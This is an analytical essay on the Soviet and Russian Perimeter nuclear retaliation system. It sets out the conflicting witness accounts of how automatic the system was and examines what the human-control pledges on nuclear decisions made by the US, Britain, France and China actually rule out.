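# The Soviet Perimeter system and what nuclear human-control pledges give up

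## Nuclear retaliation, human control and the question of cost

Perimeter is a Soviet, now Russian, system for ordering nuclear retaliation after an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Its designers automated most of the steps between the attack and the launch order. Four other nuclear powers, the United States, Britain, France and China, have since publicly pledged that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. No treaty binds them to these human-control pledges. The pledges may restrain states from building something dangerous, or they may only rule out what no state intended to do. Judging which is true requires knowing what these states had built, planned or wanted, and before that, why any government would consider taking people out of such a decision.

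### From leader to weapon

A launch order has to travel from one person to crews who may be underground, in the air or under the sea. Specialists call the equipment that carries it nuclear command, control and communications. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) repeats an estimate that the American version consists of roughly 250 systems. It starts with satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch and radars that track the missile in flight. Warning centres compare data from the two because a fault in one type of sensor is unlikely to show up in the other.

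If the sensors indicate an attack, senior officers and officials explain the options to the president in an emergency conference. Only the president can order a launch, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to a companion paper on launch authority from the Congressional Research Service. An aide who stays close to the president carries the prepared war plans in a satchel called the "football".

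Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman missiles (the American land-based force), became a persistent critic of the launch procedure. His *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) describes how the president's order reaches the crews. The president reads out a code from a personal card, and staff in the Pentagon's war room check it. They then send a very short message directly to the crews. It specifies the war plan and starting time, and includes a code that unlocks the weapons and another that the crews compare with one locked in their safe. If the codes match, the crews take the order to be the president's. As many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's decision, while submarines would need about fifteen minutes.

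Russia divides the authority differently. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) describes a command network named Kazbek, in which the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each hold a portable terminal. The rocket forces' command posts receive permission to launch only when at least two of the three send their codes.

Both arrangements have to work fast. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Detecting the missile and transmitting the order take up part of that time, and some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Blair's estimate was six minutes or less in some situations, after a briefing that might last 30 seconds.

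An attacker who could never hope to destroy every missile might therefore attempt a decapitation strike, which aims to kill the leaders or cut the communications needed to order retaliation. This strategy relies on the safeguards just described, because the codes and locks that stop a rogue officer from starting a war also stop a loyal officer from retaliating when the leaders are dead. A state can thus keep most of its warheads and still lose its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, because nobody is left who can give a valid order.

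### Four remedies

The most familiar remedy is to put missiles on submarines that an enemy cannot find. Blair wanted American deterrence to rest on them, since a submarine can wait months for instructions and nobody has to decide while warheads are in the air. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, notes that American policy already allows a president to "ride out" an attack and answer it later with the forces that remain. Dumbacher, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, worked on the American side of the 2024 pledge with China. But someone who can send the submarines an order must also survive. The United States keeps airborne command posts for this purpose, along with aircraft that relay messages to submarines, and Blair's own plan depended on moving the president to safety quickly.

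The opposite approach, launch on warning, means launching after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land, so that the leader is still alive to give the order and the missiles are gone when the enemy warheads arrive. According to records collected by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that gets American documents declassified, Harold Brown liked the idea in 1970 because it made an attack on the missile fields look unattractive to Moscow. Later that decade, as defence secretary, he backed a version of it in the war plan. The objection is that warning systems are sometimes wrong and a ballistic missile cannot be called back. William Odom, then on the White House staff, argued in 1979 that the sensors were "just not good enough", and that the American missiles would in any case hit empty silos. On 9 November that year, American command centres received a false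 warning of attack. The Reagan administration decided not to rely on launch on warning irrevocably, but to leave Soviet planners unsure whether the United States would use it.

Under launch on warning, a human still makes the decision, though perhaps only in a limited sense. Blair described the American procedure as acting out a prepared script, in which everyone expects the president to approve a response at once. A president with six minutes and a recommendation is formally in control, but a general promise to keep humans in charge does not address how much judgement the president exercises.

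Under pre-delegation, leaders authorize subordinates in advance to launch if the leadership cannot be reached. President Eisenhower gave this authority to the heads of a few major commands, including Strategic Air Command and the American forces in Europe. The historian Burr published Eisenhower's instructions in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001). The commanders could use nuclear weapons if, for example, a nuclear attack on the United States had begun and they could not contact the president, and their authority lapsed once contact was possible again. Eisenhower edited the drafts himself, worried that someone might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". Yet the instructions went further than surviving a decapitation strike required, because they also covered a major assault on American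 forces abroad and did not clearly limit the nuclear response to nuclear attacks. Pre-delegation is risky because it lets more people start a nuclear war, based on their own reading of a confused situation. Blair wrote in 2018 that Washington had rolled the practice back at the end of the Cold War.

Automatic retaliation replaces those officers with a machine. Leaders activate the system, perhaps during a crisis, and it issues the launch order once set conditions are met, with no further human decision. If a human must still act between activation and launch, the retaliation is semi-automatic. Both versions take pressure off a leader who fears decapitation, because the leader can wait to see whether a warning is real. Neither requires trusting generals with the authority to start a war. In the fully automatic version, however, nobody is there to notice that an earthquake or a broken cable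 has caused a false alarm.

Pre-delegation and an automated system such as Perimeter are more alike than they look. In an early public account of Perimeter, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) treated pre-delegation as the American counterpart of the Soviet system, with simpler equipment and the power to launch spread among more people. Both had similar triggers, namely lost contact with the national leadership and signs of nuclear explosions at home. An officer weighed those signs in the American system, while electronic devices did so in the Soviet one, on Blair's account. Human-control pledges concern this difference, so a government worried about decapitation could rule out the automated system and still choose pre-delegation, submarines or early launch.

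### In the loop, on the loop, and automation without AI

The usual vocabulary for the human role comes from conventional weapons. Under the definitions in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a human is in the loop when the weapon needs a person to select the target and authorise the attack. A human on the loop supervises the weapon and can stop it, but it otherwise proceeds without approval. With the human out of the loop, the weapon operates by itself. In nuclear retaliation, a human in the loop must act before any missile can launch, while a human on the loop must act to prevent a launch. If blast or radio failure has disabled that person, only the system with a human on the loop will launch.

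An outsider inspecting a weapon cannot always tell what role humans play in its use. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, an American attack drone. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but its manufacturer's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call. The same drone could operate either way. Perimeter is a harder case. RAND, the American research organisation, describes it as an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from the national leadership. In Blair's 1993 account, a small team is on hand to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". Both descriptions can be true, but neither settles whether the team may refuse, which determines whether its members are in the loop in any meaningful sense.

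Governments have not settled what human control of nuclear decisions covers. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found broad agreement that humans should keep control, but no agreed list of the actions this includes. The nuclear pledge is a special case, and the rules for other weapons cannot fill the gap. The United States does not require a human in the loop for every autonomous weapon, although people often cite such a requirement, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

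Discussions of the pledges also tend to conflate automation and AI. An automated system, in the ordinary sense, follows steps its designers fixed beforehand, so the same input always gives the same output. A machine-learning system derives its rules from data, and its designers may be unable to predict how it will treat an unfamiliar case. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, count fixed-rule systems as an older kind of AI, which is why they can write that AI has been part of nuclear operations for decades. Limiting "AI" to systems that learn is more helpful here, because automatic retaliation does not require learning. Electronics from the 1970s could carry out a rule such as "if there are explosions and the line to the capital is dead, send the order." Ryabikhin passes on a report that AI software runs the core of Perimeter,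 but labels it unconfirmed and says that the system's characteristics are unknown, so the report deserves little weight.

Conversely, AI can be used in nuclear command without playing any part in the launch order. Most of its uses there are decision support, meaning software that gathers, filters or interprets information, or drafts options, for the people who decide. Pathfinder, an example from Mishra and Reiner, merges data from more than 300 sensors for the command that watches North American airspace. Dumbacher thinks the main danger from AI is that this kind of software will give bad information to the person who decides. A state could therefore ban AI from launch decisions and still keep an automatic system built from simple circuits, or leave the decision to a human whose whole picture of the attack comes from AI.

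### The pledges and the Soviet precedent

Britain made its pledge in its defence AI strategy in June 2022 and repeated it that August in a joint paper with the United States and France for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to the Arms Control Association. China joined in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress wrote a version of the American position into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, and the Trump administration restated the position in May 2026. Russia, long the exception among the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, said in its report to the 2026 review conference that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear affairs. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that its nuclear decisions would remain under human control,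 and Pakistan has endorsed the principle. The Association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that China and India have not endorsed the declarations of the international summits on responsible military AI. The nuclear-armed states have not agreed on rules for applying the principle of human control, and in July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major ones on how to do so.

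Perimeter matters because it is the best-documented case of a state building most of an automatic system. Without it, automatic retaliation would be hypothetical, and one could dismiss the pledges as promises not to build something imaginary. The Soviet Union funded the system, tested it and put it into service, and Ryabikhin records that the commander of Russia's rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty. So at least one government with a large arsenal and competent advisers found the reasons for such a system good enough to act on. Other governments may not have, since the Soviet leaders had their own fears and their own geography. If the Soviet leaders stopped short of full automation, the precedent also suggests that they saw reasons against it.

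### What counts as a cost

Commentators often mean different things when they call the pledges cheap or valuable, so it helps to separate four stages a capability can reach. Outsiders such as academics or retired officers may propose it, officials may study it as something their state might adopt and draw up plans, the government may fund it, and the armed forces may deploy it. A pledge makes a state give up something now only if it forbids a capability at one of the last three stages. Otherwise the pledge is costless. An article urging Washington to build a dead hand does not make the American pledge costly, however much attention it gets. A Pentagon study of how to build one would, and a budget line would do so more clearly.

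The test applies to each state separately. The same pledge might require Britain to give up nothing but oblige Russia to dismantle something. Russia might also give up nothing if Perimeter still requires a human act. The result also depends on what the pledge forbids. A pledge that covered every step of informing the leader could apply to software that states are now buying, even if one about the final decision did not.

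A pledge could also limit what a state does in the future. A state with no interest in automatic retaliation today might want it if its submarines became easier to find or its command links easier to cut. Su and colleagues warn that doubts about second-strike credibility, and the fear of falling behind, may push states towards more automation in their nuclear forces. A pledge made before that happens could still constrain a state later, provided that breaking it carries some penalty. A pledge that gives up no existing programme is therefore not necessarily worthless.

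The evidence on these questions varies in strength. The people who designed and commanded Perimeter can describe how much of it was automatic and where humans were involved, but they are recalling a secret system, sometimes decades later. The texts of the pledges, unlike testimony, establish what each government has ruled out, but they reveal little about motive. Diplomatic conduct offers a hint of motive, though a government that resists a particular wording may be protecting a programme or may simply distrust whoever proposed it. The most direct test is the record of what the four pledging states planned and bought for retaliation and for AI in nuclear command. Some of that record may be classified, so the absence of a plan from public documents cannot prove that none existed. Part of Eisenhower's instructions was still secret four decades later, apparently because, according to Burr, the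 text touched on current war plans.

Theory and experiments are more relevant to the future option. Deterrence theory can show when a state would gain from using a machine to commit itself in advance, but not that any government reasoned that way. Survey experiments can test whether automated threats frighten people more than ordinary ones, but the respondents are rarely the officials who would face such threats. Earlier bans on weapons that few states planned to build cover the longest period, so researchers can examine what happened when someone later wanted the weapon.

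## What Perimeter's builders said and what its tests showed

Perimeter began as an answer to a communications problem. In the early 1970s the Soviet General Staff, which planned the use of the country's nuclear forces, worked on making sure that nobody could launch a missile without permission. It then took up what Andrian Danilevich, a general who served there for 26 years, called "the opposite question", how to make sure the missiles would fly when the leadership wanted them to. A single military cable connected Moscow with the Far East. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the rocket forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles after an all-out American attack. Two research institutes put the figure at 6 and 10 per cent. Kalashnikov wanted better command posts and so had a reason to prefer the lowest estimate,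 but even the highest meant that nine in ten missiles could not be launched.

Danilevich spoke to a former American defence analyst who interviewed retired Soviet officials in Moscow in the early 1990s. Kalashnikov gave his figures to a Moscow research institute, whose record of the conversation was added to the same collection of interviews. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) compares their testimony with American intelligence estimates. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, contains the interview records. Soviet documents from after 1963 were almost impossible to obtain, so this account of Perimeter relies on what people remembered and were willing to tell, mostly to a former opponent.

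### From activation to launch

In peacetime, Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that the political and military leaders first had to issue a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a later launch order. Because this command launched nothing, leaders could give it when they only suspected an attack. The General Staff would then wait for proof, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. At that point the leaders could order retaliation or decide against it.

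Perimeter covered the case in which the explosions had killed those leaders. According to Podvig, the preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to issue the launch order once it had established that nuclear weapons had exploded and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. Blair writes that the General Staff activated the system by sending a "fail deadly" message to a radio station, which in a real crisis would probably be a bunker 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contained part of the unlock code that the General Staff otherwise kept to itself, so the station's crew could not have launched anything on their own before it arrived.

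Sensors then registered the physical effects of nuclear explosions, although the witnesses list different ones. Varfolomei Korobushin, the general responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, named light, radioactivity and overpressure, the sudden rise in air pressure from a blast. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, named seismic shock, light and radiation. The rule for combining the signals matters more than the list. An earthquake produces no flash or radiation, so it could trip a system that needed only one signal but not one that needed several at once. Korobushin spoke of a "combination", while the record of an interview with Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party's defence industry department, joins the signals with "or". Both records were written up from notes, so their wording cannot establish which rule the system used.

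The next step was a check on communications. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009), if the sensors detected an attack, the system would try to reach the political and military leaders, and retaliation would go ahead only if it could not reach them. Blair likewise mentions electronic devices that register a break in contact with the General Staff. Korobushin and Kataev described no such check. Without it, one accidental explosion during a crisis could have launched the arsenal while the leaders were alive and able to decide. Korobushin and Kataev may have left the check out of a short answer, since Surikov, who says he designed the trigger, intended the trigger for when leaders were dead or unable to communicate.

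Valery Yarynich, a colonel who helped build Perimeter, said that people were at this point in the chain. Thompson interviewed him for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). According to a passage from that article, quoted in a student's blog post, *The Doomsday Machine* (2009), once the line to the General Staff went dead, launch authority bypassed the normal layers of command and passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. In the most popular version of the story, three duty officers sit in a globe-shaped concrete bunker deep underground.

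The launch order then had to reach missiles across a continent where an attack had probably wrecked the cables and radio masts. Command rockets solved this problem by carrying radio transmitters that broadcast launch orders in flight. The United States had a version too. Korobushin said that the silos for the Soviet command rockets could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, against a little over 100 for ordinary missile silos. Kataev added that they stood near but outside the missile fields, with special protection against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, which destroys electronics. Each rocket was matched to a particular group of missiles.

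According to Blair, the radio station could send the order through a buried antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. The rockets would record the instructions, launch themselves and transmit them during a flight of about 30 minutes over all the missile fields. The nuclear missiles, including those on trucks, would launch on receiving the signal, without any action by their crews. Kataev said the plan assumed new targets for these missiles, namely economic targets and infrastructure, since by then there would be little point in aiming at American silos.

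Kataev's account differs from Blair's and Podvig's on where the decision to fire the command rockets was made. He placed the automatic triggers at the rockets. Someone at the centre would unblock the system, and the sensors connected to each rocket would then trigger its launch, with no role for duty officers in a bunker. Blair and Podvig describe a central post that forms the order and sends it out. Perhaps Kataev was describing the design that Surikov drew up, while Blair and Podvig were describing the system that went into service. No witness says so, but this would explain much of the confusion.

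### The exercise of 13 November 1984

The best evidence that the equipment worked comes from a Soviet exercise on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart, which looked like an ordinary test. Blair reconstructed the rest from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details.

The General Staff opened the exercise by sending the activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to the radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to the Kapustin Yar test site, where an SS-20, normally a medium-range nuclear missile, served as the command rocket. When it came within radio range of missile fields in Kazakhstan, it relayed the order to an SS-18, an intercontinental missile. The SS-18 left its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka,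 on the Pacific coast.

If Blair's informants were right, the exercise proved that a chain of radio messages could launch an intercontinental missile, but it proved much less about the role of the people in that chain. Satellites and radars can record when a missile took off and where it went, and receivers may pick up what it transmitted. But an officer turning a key in the bunker would have transmitted the same order as a relay closing on its own. Timing doesn't distinguish them either, because designers can build a delay into a machine and a trained officer can act within seconds.

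The SS-18 launched 40 minutes after the command rocket. Blair writes that command rockets transmit during a 30-minute flight, so the SS-18 must have launched at least ten minutes after it could last have received the order. A programmed delay, a safety hold imposed by the test range, or a silo crew that had to approve the launch would each explain the gap. An observer who saw only the two launches could not tell which explanation was correct.

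The exercise also could not have tested the first half of the system under realistic conditions, because no nuclear weapon had exploded near Moscow and the General Staff was alive and running the test. Somebody must have simulated the sensor readings and the broken line, or skipped them. To learn whether the order needed a human act, an outsider would have to see something from inside the station, such as its wiring or operating manual. Even James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, had no such knowledge to offer in 2009. When Thompson told him about the system, ABC News reports, he replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

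### Was there a fully automatic version?

That leaves the witnesses, who contradict each other.

| Witness | Position | What he said about automatic launch |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, December 1992 | First deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces for ten years | It exists. Once leaders activate it in a crisis, nobody needs to push a button |
| Danilevich, December 1992 | Adviser on doctrine to the chiefs of the General Staff | The idea existed, but was too dangerous and went no further |
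| Kataev, June 1993 | Senior adviser in the party's defence industry department | It is one of two ways to fire the command rockets |
| Surikov, September 1993 | Deputy director of the main missile research institute | He designed it, and the chief of the General Staff turned it down |
| Blair's sources, October 1993 | Unnamed designers and operators | Everything is automatic except some "mechanical procedures" |
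| Yarynich, 2009 | Colonel in the rocket forces and on the General Staff | Officers in a bunker hold the launch authority |

Two of the witnesses, Korobushin and Kataev, say that a fully automatic version was in service, but their accounts are not fully independent. Hines and colleagues record that Korobushin was interviewed in Kataev's office and that Kataev joined in. When Kataev confirmed the story six months later, he had probably heard it in that interview, if he did not already know it. He did have his own access to information. The Online Archive of California lists him as an adviser to Gorbachev, and his papers there include memoranda and diaries on Soviet military policy. But he told his interviewer that the defence industry department developed weapons and handed them over, and that its specialists did not control what the army did with them. He was therefore better placed to know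 what industry had designed than how the General Staff had set it up.

Korobushin was better placed to know, since control systems were his job, but the setting of his remark is a reason for caution. He was answering a question about Presidential Directive 59, an American nuclear policy that Soviet officers read as a plan to kill their leaders in a surprise attack. He said the directive "would have been futile", because the Dead Hand would have launched every remaining missile anyway. Hines recalls that he brought up the Dead Hand spontaneously and with anger. A proud officer telling an American that the attack would have failed had little reason to dwell on a human step that might have weakened the threat.

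Another of Korobushin's answers conflicts with a colleague's. He insisted that Soviet planners had never considered limited nuclear strikes, even in theory, and said he knew this because he had taken part in every nuclear exercise. But Danilevich, who wrote the analyses for the top-level exercises, described scenarios from the 1980s in which the Soviet side answered twenty nuclear strikes with fifteen. Either Korobushin was outside the small circle that saw these scenarios or he was not being candid. Iurii Kirshin, another General Staff officer, thought Korobushin was outside the circle. He told Hines that Korobushin knew the technology but not necessarily the context of his orders, and that Danilevich was among the best-informed men in the armed forces on strategy. That comparison concerned doctrine, and Korobushin might still have been the better witness on what equipment the rocket forces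 had installed.

Danilevich was interviewed four days after Korobushin, this time on tape. He first said that after a massive hit, confirmed by seismic activity, a missile took off and signalled the rest to launch, which sounds like the automatic version. The interviewer then pointed out that in the American system somebody had to push a button to launch the command rocket. Danilevich replied, "Yes, that's right", without making clear whether he also meant the Soviet system. A few minutes later he called the fully automatic version "a dangerous business because automation is automation" and said it could start a nuclear war by accident. Part of his next remark is unclear on the tape, and the transcriber guessed that he said the idea was "not being realized", but he went on to say plainly that it had been rejected and not developed in practice.

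Surikov's account explains how this could have happened. He said that he and his subordinates designed the sensor trigger and that the head of his institute and the party secretary for military industry approved it. Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it, and the trigger "was never realized". Engineers do not usually invent the failure of their own projects, so his admission deserves some weight. But Surikov could speak only for his own design, and he might not have known if another bureau had built a different one.

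According to Surikov, Korobushin was the adviser who persuaded Akhromeyev to reject the trigger. Yet Korobushin is also the main witness that the automatic version was in service. Akhromeyev could not resolve this contradiction because he had killed himself in 1991. Korobushin may have advised against Surikov's trigger and accepted another. Or he may have used the name Dead Hand loosely for the whole system of command rockets, which certainly existed, without distinguishing the rockets from the device that fired them.

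The dates suggest that people did confuse the command rockets with the automatic trigger. Korobushin said that a system able to order missile launches was developed in 1977, and KPBS (2009) dated Perimeter to 1984. Asked about the missiles, not the automatic trigger, Kataev said they were "definitely operational by the early 1980s". The interviewer inferred that Akhromeyev rejected the trigger after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984. If so, the command rockets were already in place when the General Staff decided against automating them.

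Hines concluded that the command rockets had very probably been deployed, and that the automatic trigger had reached the design stage and possibly a prototype. He could not tell whether the trigger had ever been fully deployed. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, also left the question open, but noted that Blair and the historian Steven Zaloga believed the trigger had become operational.

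Soviet documents have since shifted the balance of evidence against that view. According to Podvig, they show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which leaders would switch on during a period of threat and tell the adversary about. The idea did not win enough support among the leadership, and the command system never operated in that mode. This agrees with what Danilevich and Surikov recalled, but it rests on documents rather than memory. The documents do not quite rule out that somebody installed the equipment and left it disconnected, but the available evidence indicates that the Soviet Union designed a fully automatic version and decided not to use it.

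### Could the duty officers refuse?

Rejecting the automatic version means that somebody had to act before the missiles could launch, but that person may not have been free to refuse. Podvig thinks someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, but he also writes that outsiders don't know how much autonomy the operators of the reserve command post had. His description of the launch conditions draws on Yarynich's 2003 book, so he and Thompson both rely partly on Yarynich.

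Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do if he were alone in the bunker, and Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button." His answer suggests that he thought refusal was possible. But Thompson also notes that the situation would do little to encourage it. The officer would be cut off underground, with sensors indicating that his country had been destroyed and a checklist in front of him that he had trained to follow.

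Blair's phrase about "mechanical procedures" can be read in a way that fits this picture. He does not say whether the order could go out before the team had carried out its procedures. If it could not, every member had a physical veto, whatever the regulations said, and the system was semi-automatic. The procedures may instead have only kept the equipment running, in which case the order could have gone out without them. Blair writes that the apparatus itself forms the order once its devices register the broken link and the explosions, which suggests that the team's role was minor.

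Even an officer with full authority to refuse would have needed a way to tell a real attack from a false one. By design, he would have lost contact with everyone who might know. His information would have come from the same sensors that had started the process, so his judgement could add little unless he could feel the explosions himself or reach another post by radio. He could still refuse on moral grounds, or because the readings looked wrong. That is a safeguard, but it protects better against a faulty machine than against a misleading situation. Whether such an arrangement would satisfy a human-control pledge depends on the pledge's wording.

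### A brake on hasty launches?

Perimeter's builders presented it as a way to make nuclear war less likely. In a passage excerpted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson wrote that the Soviets also built the system "to deter themselves". If Perimeter was on, a leader who had only minutes to judge a warning could afford to wait. If the alarm was false, there would be no explosions and nothing would happen. If it was real, the missiles would launch even if the leader was dead. Yarynich told Thompson, "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military."

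The argument also explains the secrecy. If Perimeter was meant to calm the Kremlin, the Soviets didn't need to tell Washington about it, as they would have if it were meant to frighten the Americans. Thompson also mentions a more ordinary reason, that the Soviets feared the Americans would find a way to disable it.

Some of what is known about Soviet procedure supports the argument. Podvig describes a system built around waiting. The preliminary command did not commit anyone to a launch, and the leadership might well have treated a single explosion as an accident. Planners in the late 1960s had studied launch on warning but preferred to ride out an attack before responding. That choice required a way to get orders through after the attack, and Perimeter was one.

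But the Soviet Union already had other reasons for waiting before Perimeter existed. It had no radars near American territory, so its leaders would have had very little time to act on a warning. American missiles in the 1970s were also not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. Perimeter made the existing policy of waiting more workable, but it is harder to show that the system changed what any leader would have done.

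Korobushin, by contrast, said the command system's main objective was to be able to launch "as soon as launches were detected". Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed, and the order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, so leaders could spend more than ten minutes deciding and still launch in time. He asked why else the country would have spent billions of rubles on the system. Podvig disagrees with him about Soviet policy, at least before the 1980s. In that decade, planning moved towards launching while an attack was still under way, but Podvig writes that even then the order was to depend on detecting explosions.

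The command rockets allowed a leader to wait, but also to launch quickly. Kataev explained that the centre could fire them deliberately when an attack was minutes away and the normal launch procedure would take too long. How they would have been used depended on the people in charge, and Surikov thought the best-informed of them preferred to strike first because they did not trust the system to work after an attack. Kalashnikov shared their doubts, and said in 1993 that the improvements made since his calculations had not reduced the problem much.

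The leaders would also have had to know the system well enough to rely on it. Danilevich recalled a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had to press a button to order a simulated retaliation. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand shook, and he repeatedly asked the defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. According to Danilevich, the political leadership did not take part in another nuclear exercise before 1990 and never again asked seriously about nuclear strategy. Brezhnev might well have welcomed a machine that took the responsibility from him, but leaders so unfamiliar with the procedures might not have thought of Perimeter in the ten minutes when it mattered.

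No known crisis tested Perimeter. On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported several missile launches from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, looked for visual confirmation, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. The restraint came from a person who distrusted his instruments, and Perimeter plays no part in the accounts. Kataev described the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period", in which his department kept someone on duty every night. He did not mention anyone activating Perimeter, although it is hard to think of a time when there was more reason to do so.

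Perimeter also adds a danger that the restraint argument tends to leave out. Leaders would activate it during a crisis, when a single nuclear explosion, an accident or a severed cable is most likely, and once it is on, sensor errors matter. When an interviewer asked General Korobushin about earthquakes, he replied only that the system was normally off, which addresses the risk in peacetime but not in a crisis. A RAND report hosted by Russia Matters lists a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three routes to an accidental launch.

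The argument that Perimeter encouraged restraint therefore reasonably explains why some engineers and officers wanted it. The argument is strongest for the semi-automatic version, in which a person might notice that something is wrong. But the claim that the system actually achieved restraint rests on the word of people who were proud of their work. Yarynich was probably sincere, since he took a risk in talking and feared for his safety, but he could still have been wrong about what a frightened leader would do.

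### Perimeter today

Little is officially on record about the present system. The commander of the rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was then on duty, but that does not establish how it works or what the people in the bunker are allowed to do.

Most of the rest comes from former officers and the journalists and researchers who spoke to them. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly to modernise the system and keep it on alert. Yarynich told Thompson in 2009 that it was continuously being upgraded, though his uncertainty about the button suggests that he no longer had detailed knowledge. Thompson told ABC News that it was still in place "on lower alert". No official source supports that detail, the three officers in the round bunker, or the reports of artificial intelligence at the system's core. These claims may be true, but they have spread mostly through articles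 repeating earlier articles.

Published Russian doctrine is relevant to the restraint argument but doesn't settle it. Since 2020, Russia has reserved the right in that doctrine to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and in 2024 it widened this to cover a massive launch of air and space weapons. A state that trusted Perimeter completely would have less need for such an option. Podvig suspects the wording may be meant partly to keep an attacker uncertain. He thinks the basic procedures are probably still those of the Soviet period, because the geography that shaped them has not changed.

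Russian politicians have used Perimeter as a public threat, which its builders did not do for years. On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, was trading insults with Donald Trump online. He advised Trump to remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, while joking that it does not exist in nature. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response. Medvedev has no known role in launching nuclear weapons, and his taunt contained no information about the system. It relied on the popular image of a machine that cannot be stopped, a version that Danilevich and Surikov said the General Staff had rejected.

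## What the texts of the pledges rule out

None of the human-control pledges mentions retaliation after an attack has killed a country's leaders. Whether a government could run a system like Perimeter without breaking its pledge depends on a few general phrases, and the four governments did not all use the same wording.

### The decision and the steps around it

The UK government promised in its June 2022 defence AI strategy to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. The next month, it joined France and the United States in promising "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. The joint promise appears in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for that year's NPT review conference.

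Later texts from these countries mostly reuse that formula. In the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, published that October, the U.S. Department of Defense promised a human "in the loop" in place of human control and involvement, and wrote of "decisions by the President" in place of sovereign decisions. REAIM (2024), a summit on military AI in Seoul, used the joint wording in its *Blueprint for Action*, without prejudice to the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. France recalled the 2022 commitment in its report to the 2026 NPT conference, according to the Arms Control Association, and the Trump administration's report to the same conference contained a slightly shortened American version.

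Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a much shorter statement when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same sentence the next day in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), so neither side can dismiss it as the other's paraphrase. China's first readout, which the newsletter Pekingnology (2024) printed beside the American one, also included the nuclear sentence but omitted the accompanying call for caution in developing military AI.

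The joint formula covers the steps before and after a decision but, read literally, not the decision itself. On that reading, a machine could decide as long as people supplied its information and carried out its orders. The three governments can hardly have meant that, and the American version rules out that reading by naming the President. The Lima formula covers the decision but none of the steps around it. Even on an ordinary reading, a government could hand its whole warning system over to software, leave one person to accept or reject the result, and comply.

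Two texts fit neither pattern. In the *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, the U.S. Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. This wording keeps "execution" but drops "informing". China's white paper on arms control of November 2025, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, calls for human beings to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The quoted sentence does not name nuclear weapons or specify which systems are relevant.

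### Whose control?

The Lima sentence requires only human control, so either a president or a colonel in a bunker would satisfy it. The joint paper is slightly narrower because it refers to "sovereign" decisions, which presumably means decisions the state has authorised. The American versions name the President, and the British one requires political control.

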